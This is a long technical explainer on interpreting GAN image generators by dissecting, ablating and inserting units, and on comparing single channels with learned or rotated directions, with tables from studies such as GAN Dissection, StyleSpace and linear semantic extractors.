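Ablation sets the chosen values of the units in U to zero, which produces the image x_a. Insertion sets them to k, a list with one fixed value per unit, which produces x_i. The rest of the layer stays the same, so any difference between the two images comes from the units in U. Bau and colleagues say that U causes an object if the object appears in x_i and disappears from x_a.

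The average causal effect (ACE) turns this into a number. If s is 1 where the segmentation network finds a tree and 0 elsewhere, then:

ACE = average of s(x_i) − average of s(x_a)

The averages are over many latent vectors and locations. If trees cover 50% of the tested area when the units are on and 9% when they are off, the ACE is 0.41. To compare rare objects with common ones, Bau and colleagues divide the ACE by the object's average share of the unmodified images. If trees normally cover 20%, the result is 2.05.

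The ACE combines the effects of insertion and removal, so a set of units can have a high ACE because it adds trees easily, even if switching it off removes few of them. Looking at the two effects separately is therefore more informative.

### Searching for a causal set

A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ possible sets of 20, far too many to test. In 2019, Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a weight, α, between 0 and 1, which controls how strongly the intervention changes it:

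partial ablation: r becomes (1 − α) × r

partial insertion: r becomes (1 − α) × r + α × k

If α is 0.25, ablation removes a quarter of the unit's value, and insertion moves the value a quarter of the way to k. Because the weights can change gradually, a program can improve them by gradient descent, the same kind of small, repeated adjustment that trains a network. The search has four steps:

1. Set each unit's starting weight to its IoU with the object, divided by the highest IoU of any unit in the layer. The best-matching unit starts at 1, and a unit with half its IoU starts at 0.5.
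2. Sample latent vectors and locations. Half of the locations show the object. The other half don't, but would if every unit there were at its value in k.
3. Adjust the weights to minimise −ACE + λ‖α‖, keeping each weight between 0 and 1.
4. Keep the 20 largest weights and set the others to zero.

Without the selection in step 2, most locations would be uninformative. Much of a church image, for example, is sky, grass or trees, where doors don't appear. In step 3, ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large weights. The penalty favours small weights but rarely makes a useful one exactly zero, so step 4 is needed to get a small set. Using 20 units for every object also makes the results easier to compare.

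The search starts from each unit's IoU with the object, which gives matched units an advantage, but it can still lower their weights if they have little effect. It can also raise the weight of a unit that overlaps poorly with the object but helps to generate it.

The insertion value, k, differs between the two studies. The 2019 study set a unit's value for doors to its average activation over the cells that show a door, weighting each cell by the fraction the door covers. If a unit's activation is 6 in a cell that is all door and 2 in a cell that is a quarter door, its insertion value is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 1.25, or 5.2. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used the unit's activation threshold, the value its activation exceeds at 1% of positions. This value is high for the unit but within its normal range, and it is the same for every object.

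| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| How the 20 units are selected | Largest weights after the search | Highest IoU with the object |
| Value for ablation | Zero | Zero |
| Value for insertion | Average where the object is present | The unit's activation threshold |

The 2020 procedure tests more directly whether matched units cause objects, because it selects units only by their overlap. The 2019 search selects units partly for their effect, so a large effect is less surprising.

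### Removing trees, people and chairs

In 2020, Bau and colleagues ranked the units in layer4 of the church generator by their IoU with trees and ablated increasingly large sets of them. Ablating the top 20 reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 generated images. Trees became fewer and smaller, while buildings stayed the same and the images looked about as realistic as before. This is good evidence that at least some of the matched units help draw trees, though nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

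In the 2019 paper, Bau and colleagues ablated increasingly large sets of tree units, selected either by overlap or by the search. They present the search as the way to get a stronger effect, but they show the difference only as curves and don't state its size. One would expect the search to do better, since it optimises for causal effect. The 2020 result shows that overlap alone is enough to find a set with a substantial effect.

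When the tree units are ablated, walls and windows appear where trees had covered part of a church. Bau and colleagues (2020) conclude that the generator computes details of the building that the tree would normally hide. But the later layers could also fill the gap using the visible wall next to it, since their filters combine neighbouring locations. One could test this by replacing the other units' values at the tree's location with those from an unrelated image. If the same wall still appeared, the information would have to come from its surroundings.

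Some objects are harder to remove than others. For the conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues used the 2019 search to find 20 units for each of five objects, ablated them, and measured how many of the object's pixels disappeared in 1,000 images. Ablation removed most of the people, curtains and windows. It made tables and chairs smaller and less dense but rarely eliminated them.

GAN Dissection also ablated units matched to windows in generators trained on five types of scene. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but removing them from bedrooms was as hard as removing tables and chairs from conference rooms. The paper suggests that the difficulty depends on how optional an object is in the scenes the generator learned to produce. It points out that chairs are part of what makes a room a conference room, and that modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows.

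This is plausible, but the result could also be due to ablating only 20 units. The dining-room generator has 31 units that match tables or their parts, so if the conference-room generator has a similar number, ablating 20 would leave several working. If ablating 60 units removed the chairs completely, the limit of 20 would be the better explanation.

In some scenes, ablating the window units replaced windows with paintings. The segmentation network no longer classifies the area as a window, although a framed rectangle remains on the wall. The window units may therefore help determine what kind of rectangle the generator draws, while other units determine whether it draws one.

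Ablation experiments on the VGG-16 scene classifier include a test that the generator experiments lack. Bau and colleagues measured how well the classifier distinguished ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Units in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% |
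| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important units match snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 lowered the classifier's accuracy over all 365 scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The last row shows that these 20 units are nearly enough on their own to recognise a ski resort. The equivalent test for the church generator would be to keep only the tree units and check whether it still draws trees.

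Bau and colleagues also found that units in the classifier that were important for many scenes tended to have higher IoUs. This makes the classifier's matches less likely to be incidental, but doesn't show the same for generators.

### Adding doors

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested insertion by switching on 20 door units at a single location in the 8×8 grid of the church generator's layer4. They did this at every location in 10,000 images, making 640,000 insertions, and counted the new door pixels.

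Bau and colleagues could easily add doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but could hardly ever add one to a tree or the sky. The size, style and position of the new doors depended on the building. Their 2019 project page shows the same units producing a large, heavy door in a stone wall and a small curtain door in a hut. The units therefore make a door more likely at a given location, and the other values in the layer help determine what it looks like.

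Some of the new door pixels belong to doors the building already had, because an insertion near an existing door can make that door bigger.

To find out why the same change has different results, Bau and colleagues traced it through the later layers. They inserted the door units at a sample of locations and measured how much every unit in each later layer changed. They divided each unit's change by that unit's average absolute value, so that units with large values didn't dominate, and then averaged the results over each layer.

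The effect of inserting a door grew from layer to layer and peaked in layer12. In layer14, it was stronger if the door was inserted near a building and weaker if it was inserted near trees or sky. Bau and colleagues make the same change at layer4 in both successful and failed insertions, so the difference between them arises in later layers. They write that these layers can "veto" the door, but do not explain how.

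One possible mechanism is that each filter divides its negative sums by five but not its positive ones. Suppose the door units add 2 to the sum of a later unit. On a wall, where the sum was 1, the output rises from 1 to 3. In the sky, where the sum was −3, the output rises from −0.6 to −0.2, a fifth as much. If this happened in several layers, the signal for a door could almost vanish in the sky. The tracing results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

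### Painting with units

Bau and colleagues turned these interventions into an interactive tool called GANPaint. The user selects an object, such as "door" or "tree", and paints or erases it in part of a generated image. Each object has a set of 20 units, which in the 2020 version are the units with the highest IoU. The program activates these units at the corresponding locations when the user paints and sets them to zero when the user erases. The generator's later layers then redraw the image.

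In one example, the user paints a dome over a church's steeple, and the generator replaces the steeple with a dome that fits the building. The user only has to choose the object and the place, because the generator produces the pixels. This also limits the user's control, so painting a door in the sky will usually have no effect.

Bau and colleagues describe GANPaint as one of the first image-editing tools to use GANs, and the first to let users paint concepts by changing the activations of units. Users can easily see that the units have an effect, but they choose where to paint and which results to keep, so the measurements over 10,000 images are better evidence of how reliable the effect is.

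### Units that cause visible flaws

A unit can be important without matching any concept. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that most activated each of the 512 units in layer4 and marked the 20 units whose images had the most noticeable flaws. This took about 10 minutes. They then ablated these units and measured how realistic the images were, both with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better, and by asking paid online workers to compare each modified image with the original:

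| Images | FID | Workers who preferred the modified image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flaw units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Ablating 20 random units didn't improve the images, so the improvement depends on which units are ablated. But the FIDs come from 10,000 images that strongly activated the flaw units, which are the images most likely to have flaws. The improvement would probably be smaller across all of the generator's images. Bau and colleagues also write that this simple change beats the best GANs of the time, which doesn't follow from a test on selected images.

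The dissection vocabulary has no class for a smear or a distorted wall, so the standard method can't label these units correctly, but ablation easily demonstrates their effect. An automatic selection of the 20 units whose top images had the worst FIDs included 10 of the 20 that Bau and colleagues had picked by eye.

Later work found this automatic selection less reliable. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found that the unit with the fifth-worst FID in its layer of a church generator produced natural-looking images. They replaced the FID with a form of dissection in which the concept is "flaw". They labelled 2,000 generated images by hand as normal or flawed and trained a classifier on them. They then used GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision, to make masks of the flawed areas,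 and scored each unit by its average IoU with these masks.

They compared several corrections on 1,000 flawed images from each of three Progressive GANs. The faces come from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs:

| Images | FID, churches | FID, faces | FID, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed images, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
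| Units with the worst FIDs ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units matching flaws ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Gradual correction in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Images without flaws | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The FID-based selection improved the churches and bedrooms but made the faces worse. Matching units to flawed areas worked better in all three cases, and the gradual correction worked best. It multiplies the units in each of the early layers by a factor below 0.9 instead of setting them to zero, with a smaller factor for units that match flaws more closely.

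Tousi and colleagues also found that several units share each type of flaw. Ablating 20 units selected by either automatic method left an error in the texture of a church, but ablating 15 units hand-picked for that error removed it. Ablating more units removed more flaws but also damaged the trees and buildings. After the gradual correction, people judged only about half of the flawed images to be normal, and in some portraits the correction removed a person's glasses along with the flaw.

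Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, tried to find flaw units without labels or a second network by looking for units that are active only for a small range of latent vectors around the one that produced the image. Ablating these units raised a measure of realism for five of seven generators, but lowered it for the Progressive GANs trained on bedrooms and churches. Jeong and colleagues suggest that severe flaws may need a more sophisticated correction than ablation. *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* (2022) also links flawed areas to neurons that are rarely active.

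### Whether zero is a neutral value

Setting a unit to zero is meant to show what the generator does without it, but later layers still process the zero as they would any other value. If the unit's value is rarely close to zero, the change could disturb the image in ways that have little to do with the object the unit matches, such as a tree.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of ablating a component. Ablation deletes the information the component carries about the input, and it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant that changes the model's output least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. For the median component, using the optimal constant had 11.1% of the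 effect of replacing the value with zero, and 33.0% of the effect of replacing it with the component's average value, which also did less damage than zero.

Li and Janson list the 2020 dissection study among those that use zero ablation. Their percentages don't apply to the church generator, because the network and the task are so different. The results for trees look more specific than the effects of a general disturbance, since the buildings stay the same and the images remain realistic. But some of the 53.3% reduction could come from spoofing. Replacing each tree unit's value with its average over treeless locations would be a useful comparison.

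Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe the same problem as one of uncontrolled strength. They compare a component's value on two inputs that differ in one respect. On their scale, the original value is at +1, the value for the other input is at −1, and the midpoint is at 0. If a is the original value, b is the value for the other input and v is the value that the intervention sets, the strength is:

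λ = (2v − a − b) ÷ (a − b)

The same formula can be applied to a hypothetical tree unit. Suppose its value is 8 where there is a tree, and consider three possible values for the same place without one:

| Value with a tree | Value without a tree | Strength of setting the unit to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | −1.67 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | −1 | −0.78 |

Setting the unit to zero removes more than the tree's signal in the first case and too little of it in the last. A single ablation of 20 units could include all three cases.

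### Substitutes and unfamiliar combinations

The amount of an object that disappears can also understate the role of the ablated units, because other parts of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer's effect increased. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such compensation is often present before the ablation. In four language models, they found 68 components whose contribution changed roughly linearly with the strength of the intervention. Of these, 52 already opposed the signal that the intervention weakened, so weakening the signal also reduced their opposition.

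If generators behave similarly, some of the remaining tree pixels could come from units that respond to the ablation, and others from tree units outside the set of 20, which would have drawn them even without the ablation. The 53.3% figure doesn't measure these two sources separately.

A different problem with insertion is that values that are normal individually can form an abnormal combination, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two units whose pairs of values always lie on or inside a circle of radius 1. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the circle, but taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it.

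Switching on door units in the sky probably creates an unusual combination, in which each door unit has a value it often has on doors but the other units at that location have values for sky. No door appears, and Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator has learned a structure that prevents it from drawing one there. The result also fits a weaker explanation, that training never prepared the later layers for this combination and their response happens not to look like a door.

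A successful insertion can mislead too. Grant and colleagues construct examples in which an unnatural combination of activations triggers a hidden route through the network and still produces the expected output. By analogy, forcing door units on could produce a door by a route that the generator doesn't use for its own doors. Grant and colleagues stress that unnatural combinations aren't always harmful, for example when later layers ignore the change. Even an unusual route is acceptable for a painting tool, which only has to make the door appear, but not for an explanation of how the generator normally draws doors.

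One alternative to setting units to zero or a constant is to use their values from another generated image. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, call an intervention faithful if the generator could have produced the resulting images without it. They generate two images, copy the feature maps of a group of units from one to the other, and run the remaining layers. The copied values are normal for the group because they occurred together when the generator produced the first image.

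Besserve and colleagues applied this to several face generators. They grouped units by the parts of the image each one affected, without using concept labels. In BEGAN, a GAN that makes higher-resolution faces, copying a group transferred the hair from one face to another, and the swaps only slightly reduced image quality. But they had to copy the group's values in two successive layers to get a noticeable effect, probably because BEGAN has more layers than the simpler generators, where one layer was enough. Single-layer interventions, such as those on the church generator, may therefore miss part of what a group of units does. Copying also doesn't guarantee a faithful result, because the copied values may not fit the rest of the layer.

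### What the measurements can say about one unit

The 53.3% figure is for the whole set of 20 tree units. Ablating all 20 could have the same effect even if only 12 of them drew trees and the other 8 were just active alongside those 12. The project page's statement that unit 365 "draws trees" is therefore stronger than the published measurements support, because they don't isolate that unit.

To find the units that matter, one could ablate the set repeatedly, leaving out a different unit each time. If the result is the same without unit 365 in the set, either the unit has no effect or the others can replace it. Adding the unit to smaller sets would help distinguish these cases. The same difficulty arises in StyleGAN2, a later generator than the Progressive GAN. Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2021) write in *Network Bending* that changing a single StyleGAN2 unit normally has no meaningful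 effect, because the units are redundant.

The segmentation network is a further weakness because it both helps select the units and measures the effect of ablating them. If it consistently mislabelled a certain green texture as "tree", dissection would find units that match the texture, and ablating them would appear to remove trees. Labelling errors that ablation leaves unchanged cancel out, but errors that it removes count as an effect.

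The risk is greater for the 2019 search, which adjusts its weights to change the segmentation network's output and so could favour units that alter the labels more than the visible objects. A second segmentation network trained on different photographs could check the results, and so could people counting trees or doors before and after the intervention. Online workers provided an independent check for the flaw units, but the main texts of the two papers don't report one for trees or doors.

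## Single channels or combinations of channels

Dissection compares concepts with one unit at a time, but a generator's images don't depend on how its layers divide information among units. Suppose two units have the values a and b at some location, and someone replaces them with two mixtures:

p = 0.8a + 0.6b

q = −0.6a + 0.8b

The next layer can recover the original values, because a = 0.8p − 0.6q and b = 0.6p + 0.8q. Its filters already compute weighted sums of their inputs, so adjusting their weights keeps every image the same. But even if a matched trees, p and q may not match any labelled concept.

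This kind of mixing is a rotation, which turns the layer's axes but preserves the distances between activation patterns. It works for 512 units as well as for two. Any weighted combination of units is a direction, and a single unit is the direction with all the weight on that unit. A layer has infinitely many directions, so if concepts line up with single units, something about the network or its training must favour those directions.

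### The rotation test

In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are easier to interpret than combinations of units, using the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Earlier research had found that random combinations were as easy to interpret as single units. If so, rotating the layer should change which concepts match but not how many. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 units and dissected the 256 resulting combinations in the same way as the original units. The combinations matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units.

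The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could be adjusted to make exactly the same predictions. Bau and colleagues also applied the rotation gradually, and the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation increased.

The comparison with random directions shows that single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do, which is a low standard. In a random direction across 256 units, a typical weight is about 1/16, so even a unit that matched lamps perfectly would contribute only a small part of the mixture. Someone trying to outline lamps would choose the weights instead of drawing them at random. A combination of three units that each follow a different type of lamp, for example, could match "lamp" better than any of the three alone. The test didn't include such combinations, so it doesn't show that single units are the best directions.

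### Why the activation function matters

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) give one explanation for the result in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. The next layer can undo a rotation applied after the activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its weighted sum, but may not be able to undo one applied before it. Many classifiers use ReLU, which keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. Suppose two units have the sums (1, −1) for one image and (−1, −1) for another. ReLU turns these into (1, 0) and (0, 0), so later layers can tell the images apart. Rotating the sums by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives (0, −1.4) and (−1.4, 0). ReLU turns both into (0, 0), and no later layer can recover the difference.

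Godfrey and colleagues show that with ReLU, the next layer can fully compensate only for reordering the units or multiplying each by a positive number. Neither operation mixes units, so the activation function treats single units differently from other directions. To test whether this affects dissection, they repeated the rotation test on three classifiers trained on ImageNet:

| Network | Activation function after the tested layer | Matched units after rotation |
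|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fewer |
| ResNet-50, modified | None | About the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | More |

The two versions of ResNet-50 are the best evidence for the theory, because their designs differ only in this function. ConvNeXt fits less well, since the theory explains why rotation would not matter but not why the mixtures would match more often. Both networks without the function also had far fewer matched units.

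The Progressive GAN uses a "leaky" ReLU, which divides negative sums by five instead of setting them to zero. According to Godfrey and colleagues, the next layer can compensate for the same changes as with ordinary ReLU, so a generator's units should be special too. But their rotation tests and the one from 2017 were all on classifiers. It would be simple to rotate a generator's layer4 feature maps and score the mixtures against the same concept masks as the original units. The theory doesn't predict how far the scores should drop.

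Another experiment by Godfrey and colleagues suggests that single units capture much of a layer's structure, but that some of what two networks have in common is in combinations of units. They joined the early layers of one small classifier to the later layers of another, trained separately. When the connection could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tried. The joined network was nearly as accurate as the originals when the connection could also mix units.

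### Reading an image's layout from weighted sums

To find useful combinations in a generator, one can let a program choose the weights. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, did this with what they call a linear semantic extractor:

S = sum over layers of up(T · x)

For each layer, x is the stack of feature maps, and T is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per unit. Multiplying them gives a coarse map of scores for each class, which "up" enlarges to the size of the image. Summing these maps over the layers gives S, which has one score per class at every pixel, and each pixel gets the class with the highest score. A StyleGAN2 trained on bedrooms has 5,376 units, so each of the 16 classes has its own direction with 5,376 weights.

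Xu and Zheng generated 51,200 images with each generator, labelled them with a segmentation network, and trained the weights to predict those labels. They also trained two non-linear extractors, which can combine units in more complicated ways. One processes each layer separately through three convolutional layers, and the other refines the segmentation from coarse grids to fine ones. The table gives the mean IoU with the segmentation network's labels on 10,000 new images:

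| Generator and images | Linear | Non-linear, layer by layer | Non-linear, coarse to fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, faces | 65.5% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | 33.2% | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| Progressive GAN, churches | 51.3% | 53.0% | 49.5% |
| StyleGAN, faces | 69.1% | 70.5% | 70.1% |
| StyleGAN, bedrooms | 39.9% | 43.3% | 38.9% |
| StyleGAN, churches | 35.4% | 37.8% | 34.0% |
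| StyleGAN2, faces | 79.7% | 81.0% | 80.2% |
| StyleGAN2, bedrooms | 53.9% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| StyleGAN2, churches | 37.7% | 38.7% | 35.3% |

The linear extractor never scores far below the better of the two non-linear extractors, and it beats the coarse-to-fine one in every comparison on bedrooms and churches. Xu and Zheng conclude that the generators encode the classes linearly. A more cautious conclusion is that these particular non-linear extractors captured little that a weighted sum had missed. The linear extractor still does poorly on some classes. In the Progressive GAN's bedrooms, its IoU is 72% for walls but only 12% for tables.

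The averages also leave out the worst cases, because Xu and Zheng dropped every class on which all three extractors scored below 10%. This makes the averages hard to compare between generators. For churches, the Progressive GAN has a higher average than StyleGAN2, but its average covers only 6 classes, while StyleGAN2's covers 11. On trees alone, StyleGAN2 scores 76% and the Progressive GAN 45%.

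Xu and Zheng's results with very few labels make it less likely that the extractor, with its thousands of weights per class, learns to segment images by itself instead of revealing what the generator has learned. When they trained the extractor for StyleGAN2 on only 16 labelled images, it kept 88% of its full score on faces, 78% on bedrooms and 74% on churches. They also examined the layers separately and found that those with the most information about the classes were often near the middle of the generator, where dissection also finds most object units.

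### Why weak matches can add up to a strong one

For the Progressive GAN's bedrooms, the linear extractor's IoU is 0.70 for beds and 0.37 for windows. In the three bedroom generators that Bau and colleagues dissected, the best single unit's IoU was 0.11 to 0.29 for beds and 0.19 to 0.26 for windows.

The gap is partly due to differences in measurement. The single units are in layer4, which has an 8×8 grid, while the extractor can also use layers with much finer grids. Xu and Zheng used a different segmentation network and averaged the IoU over images instead of pooling the pixels. Their extractor only has to give the right class a higher score than the others, whereas dissection needs a threshold that separates beds from everything else.

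A follow-up paper, *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2022), removed the comparison between classes by giving each class its own yes-or-no classifier, with one direction and one threshold. For the Progressive GAN, the mean IoU fell from 31.1% to 27.7% on bedrooms and from 47.8% to 45.4% on churches. Most of the linear extractor's success therefore doesn't depend on comparing classes.

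The rest of the gap can arise because a weighted sum can outline an object that none of its units outlines alone. Suppose two units have these values in different parts of a bedroom:

| Region | Pixels | Unit A | Unit B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 100 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Curtains | 300 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Rug | 300 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Wall | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest possible IoU with the bed | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

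If the threshold for unit A is between 0 and 3, the unit is active on the bed and the curtains, and its IoU with the bed is 100/400. Raising the threshold above 3 removes the bed and leaves the curtains. Unit B has the same problem, with the rug in place of the curtains. But the sum of the two units is above 5 only on the bed, so thresholding the sum at 5 selects exactly the bed.

A filter in the next layer can use this sum as easily as either unit alone. With a threshold between 3 and 4, dissection would label unit A "curtains" and unit B "rug", each with an IoU of 1, and would find no unit for beds. The labels would be reasonable, but the lack of a bed unit wouldn't mean that the layer had no explicit information about beds. This is consistent with the rotation test, because a random mixture of 256 units is very unlikely to give A and B equal weights and the other 254 almost no weight.

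### Finding classes without labels

The linear extractor needs labels to choose its weights, so the classes come from people even if the generator learned without them. Xu and colleagues' follow-up asks whether the classes can be found from the feature maps alone. For every pixel in 256 generated images, they listed the values of several hundred units and then grouped these lists in four steps:

1. Use K-means, a standard method that groups items around averages, to form many small clusters.
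2. For each cluster, train a classifier that uses a weighted sum and a threshold to separate it from the rest.
3. Find the cluster that its classifier identifies least accurately, and merge it with the one it is most easily confused with.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen number of clusters remains.

This procedure, called KLiSH, uses no labels, but a person still has to choose how many clusters to keep, name them, and merge any that belong together. To score the clusters, Xu and colleagues matched them to the segmentation network's classes afterwards. The table compares them with plain K-means and with two methods that use labels. One of these assigns each pixel to the class with the nearest average, and the other is the linear extractor. All the scores are mean IoU on faces:

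| Face generator | KLiSH | K-means | Nearest class average, with labels | Linear extractor, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 82.7% |
| StyleGAN | 45.7% | 38.5% | 46.6% | 73.8% |
| Progressive GAN | 29.0% | 17.4% | 41.8% | 69.3% |

For StyleGAN2, KLiSH found separate clusters for eyes, noses and each lip, which is good evidence that these parts are distinct in the feature maps before anyone labels them. The evidence is much weaker for the Progressive GAN, the design used for most of the dissection results. The clusters may also partly reflect position, because the nose is nearly always in the same place in centred portraits.

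In the columns with labels, class averages do far worse than the linear extractor on all three generators. The classes can be separated by flat boundaries, but they aren't compact groups around a typical pattern. This corrects an impression from the earlier paper, where Xu and Zheng reported that class averages segmented faces reasonably well and took this as support for their geometric picture of the classes.

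In *StyleFusion*, Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues (2021) also cluster StyleGAN's activations and have a person name the clusters, which takes several minutes per type of image. They then link each unit to these regions with a measure from earlier research, the share of the unit's squared activation that falls inside the region. This measure needs no activation threshold, but it gives a perfect score for hair to a unit that is active on a tenth of the hair and nowhere else. The IoU of such a unit would be at most 0.1.

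### Matching channels by their effect

In StyleGAN2, researchers can also match single channels to image regions by observing what each channel changes. The generator converts its random numbers into a second list, w. For each layer, it computes weighted sums of w to get one scaling value per unit, which controls how strongly that unit's feature map varies. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) studied these scaling values, which they call style channels, in *StyleSpace Analysis*. The version that makes 1024×1024 faces has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 scale feature maps and 3,040 affect the conversion to colours.

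A scaling value is one number for the whole image, so it has no mask of its own to compare with a window or a wheel. Wu and colleagues instead calculated how much a slight change in the value would alter each part of the image. They kept the most affected cells of a 32×32 grid, choosing as many cells as the region covers, and calculated:

overlap = |G ∩ M| ÷ |M|²

Here G is the set of most affected cells, M is the region according to a segmentation network, and the vertical bars mean the number of cells. They repeated this for 1,000 images and recorded which region had the highest overlap in each. A channel counts as locally active if the same region comes first in most of the images and at least twice as often as any other:

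| Generator | Locally active channels | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,871 | Clothes (34.9%), hair (21%) |
| Cars | 913 | Windows (33.1%), wheels (27.3%) |
| Bedrooms | 421 | Beds (27.6%) |

In the car generator, about 302 channels are locally active for windows and 249 for wheels. Most locally active channels are in the middle layers, and none of the face generator's 3,040 colour channels are locally active.

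Dissection records where a unit is active, whether or not later layers use it, while Wu and colleagues' counts depend on where the finished image would change if the channel were adjusted. A channel could therefore count as locally active for windows in their sense even if its feature map is also high elsewhere, as long as later layers respond to it only at the windows.

The measure always keeps the most affected cells, however small the effect, so a channel with a barely visible effect on wheels can count as a wheel channel. It also requires no minimum overlap, and it divides by the square of the region's size, which favours small regions. Suppose a car's windows cover 50 cells and its body covers 400. If a channel's most affected cells include half of the window area and seven eighths of the body, the channel scores 25/2,500, or 0.01, for windows but only 350/160,000, or about 0.002, for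 the body. This may partly explain why windows and wheels lead the car results, although hair and clothes, which are often large, lead the results for faces.

Wu and colleagues also changed individual channels and looked at the resulting images. Four channels for the ear region included separate controls for whether the ear is visible, its shape, and whether it has an earring. For each region, between four and ten of the ten most localised channels controlled something Wu and colleagues considered meaningful. Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson state that changing one StyleGAN2 unit normally has no meaningful effect. This could still be true of most units, since more than two thirds of the face model's 6,048 channels were not locally active.

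Wu and colleagues' comparison with w is the closest they come to a rotation test. They trained programs to predict 31 attributes of faces, such as grey hair or a smile, from either w or the scaling values. They then measured disentanglement, which is high if each number is relevant to at most one attribute, and completeness, which is high if each attribute depends on at most one number. Both range up to 1:

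| Numbers used | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original random numbers | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Scaling values | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The scaling values are weighted sums of w plus constants, so they contain no information that w lacks. They still match the attributes much better, which suggests that single channels are unusually good directions in this generator. But there are many more scaling values than the 512 numbers in w, whereas a rotation would keep the number the same.

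### Learned directions in a classifier

A program might find directions that match concepts better than single units do, even if random directions do worse. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) tested this on classifiers in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*. Their method learns a direction and a threshold for each of a fixed number of groups, and favours assigning each image patch to only a few groups. It also uses the classifier's later layers, on the assumption that patches with ambiguous concepts should lead to uncertain predictions. The method uses no concept labels to learn the directions, and dissection names them afterwards.

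For the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, a classifier trained on scenes, they compared three sets of 512 directions:

| Directions | Matched | Distinct concepts | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | 414 | 204 | 0.07 |
| Learned directions | 407 | 269 | 0.10 |
| Principal components | 180 | 63 | 0.04 |

The learned directions matched concepts about as often as the single units did, but covered 65 more concepts because fewer of them shared a label. Of the 269 concepts, 165 are scenes, whose masks cover the whole image, and 66 are objects. The single units matched 135 scenes and 43 objects.

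Principal components are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. They are one rotation of the units, computed from the data, and they matched 69% fewer concepts than the units did. This agrees with the 2017 result.

Doumanoglou and colleagues fitted the learned directions to images from Broden, the collection that dissection then used to score them, which gave the directions one advantage over the units. The fitting didn't use the labels, but it could adapt the directions to the kinds of pictures in the collection. The researchers also didn't test any generators, so the 269 concepts only show that units aren't always the best directions in a classifier. Sparse autoencoders also search for directions, but they usually learn many more than the layer has units.

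Doumanoglou and colleagues learn two directions per concept because the best combination for detecting a concept may not be the best one for adding it. Suppose unit A's value is the room's brightness, plus 3 wherever there is a bed, and unit B's is the brightness alone. Then A − B is 3 on beds and 0 elsewhere, however bright the room is. But only A changes when a bed is present, so lowering B would raise A − B without adding a bed.

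Xu and Zheng's extractor learns only directions for detecting classes. They used it to edit images by letting the user redraw the predicted layout and then searching for a latent vector whose image fits the new layout. The whole generator produces the edited image from that vector, so a successful edit doesn't show that changing a layer's activations along the "bed" direction would add a bed.

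## The same comparison in diffusion models, and between networks

Progressive GAN and StyleGAN turn random numbers into an image in a single pass. Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it gradually, usually over many passes through the same network. Researchers can still compare a diffusion model's activation maps with concept masks, but they must first choose which pass to examine.

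### Making an image by removing noise

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to a photograph and adjusts the network to predict that noise. In one common version, the program mixes each value x in the photograph with a noise value n:

noisy value = (1 − t) × x + t × n

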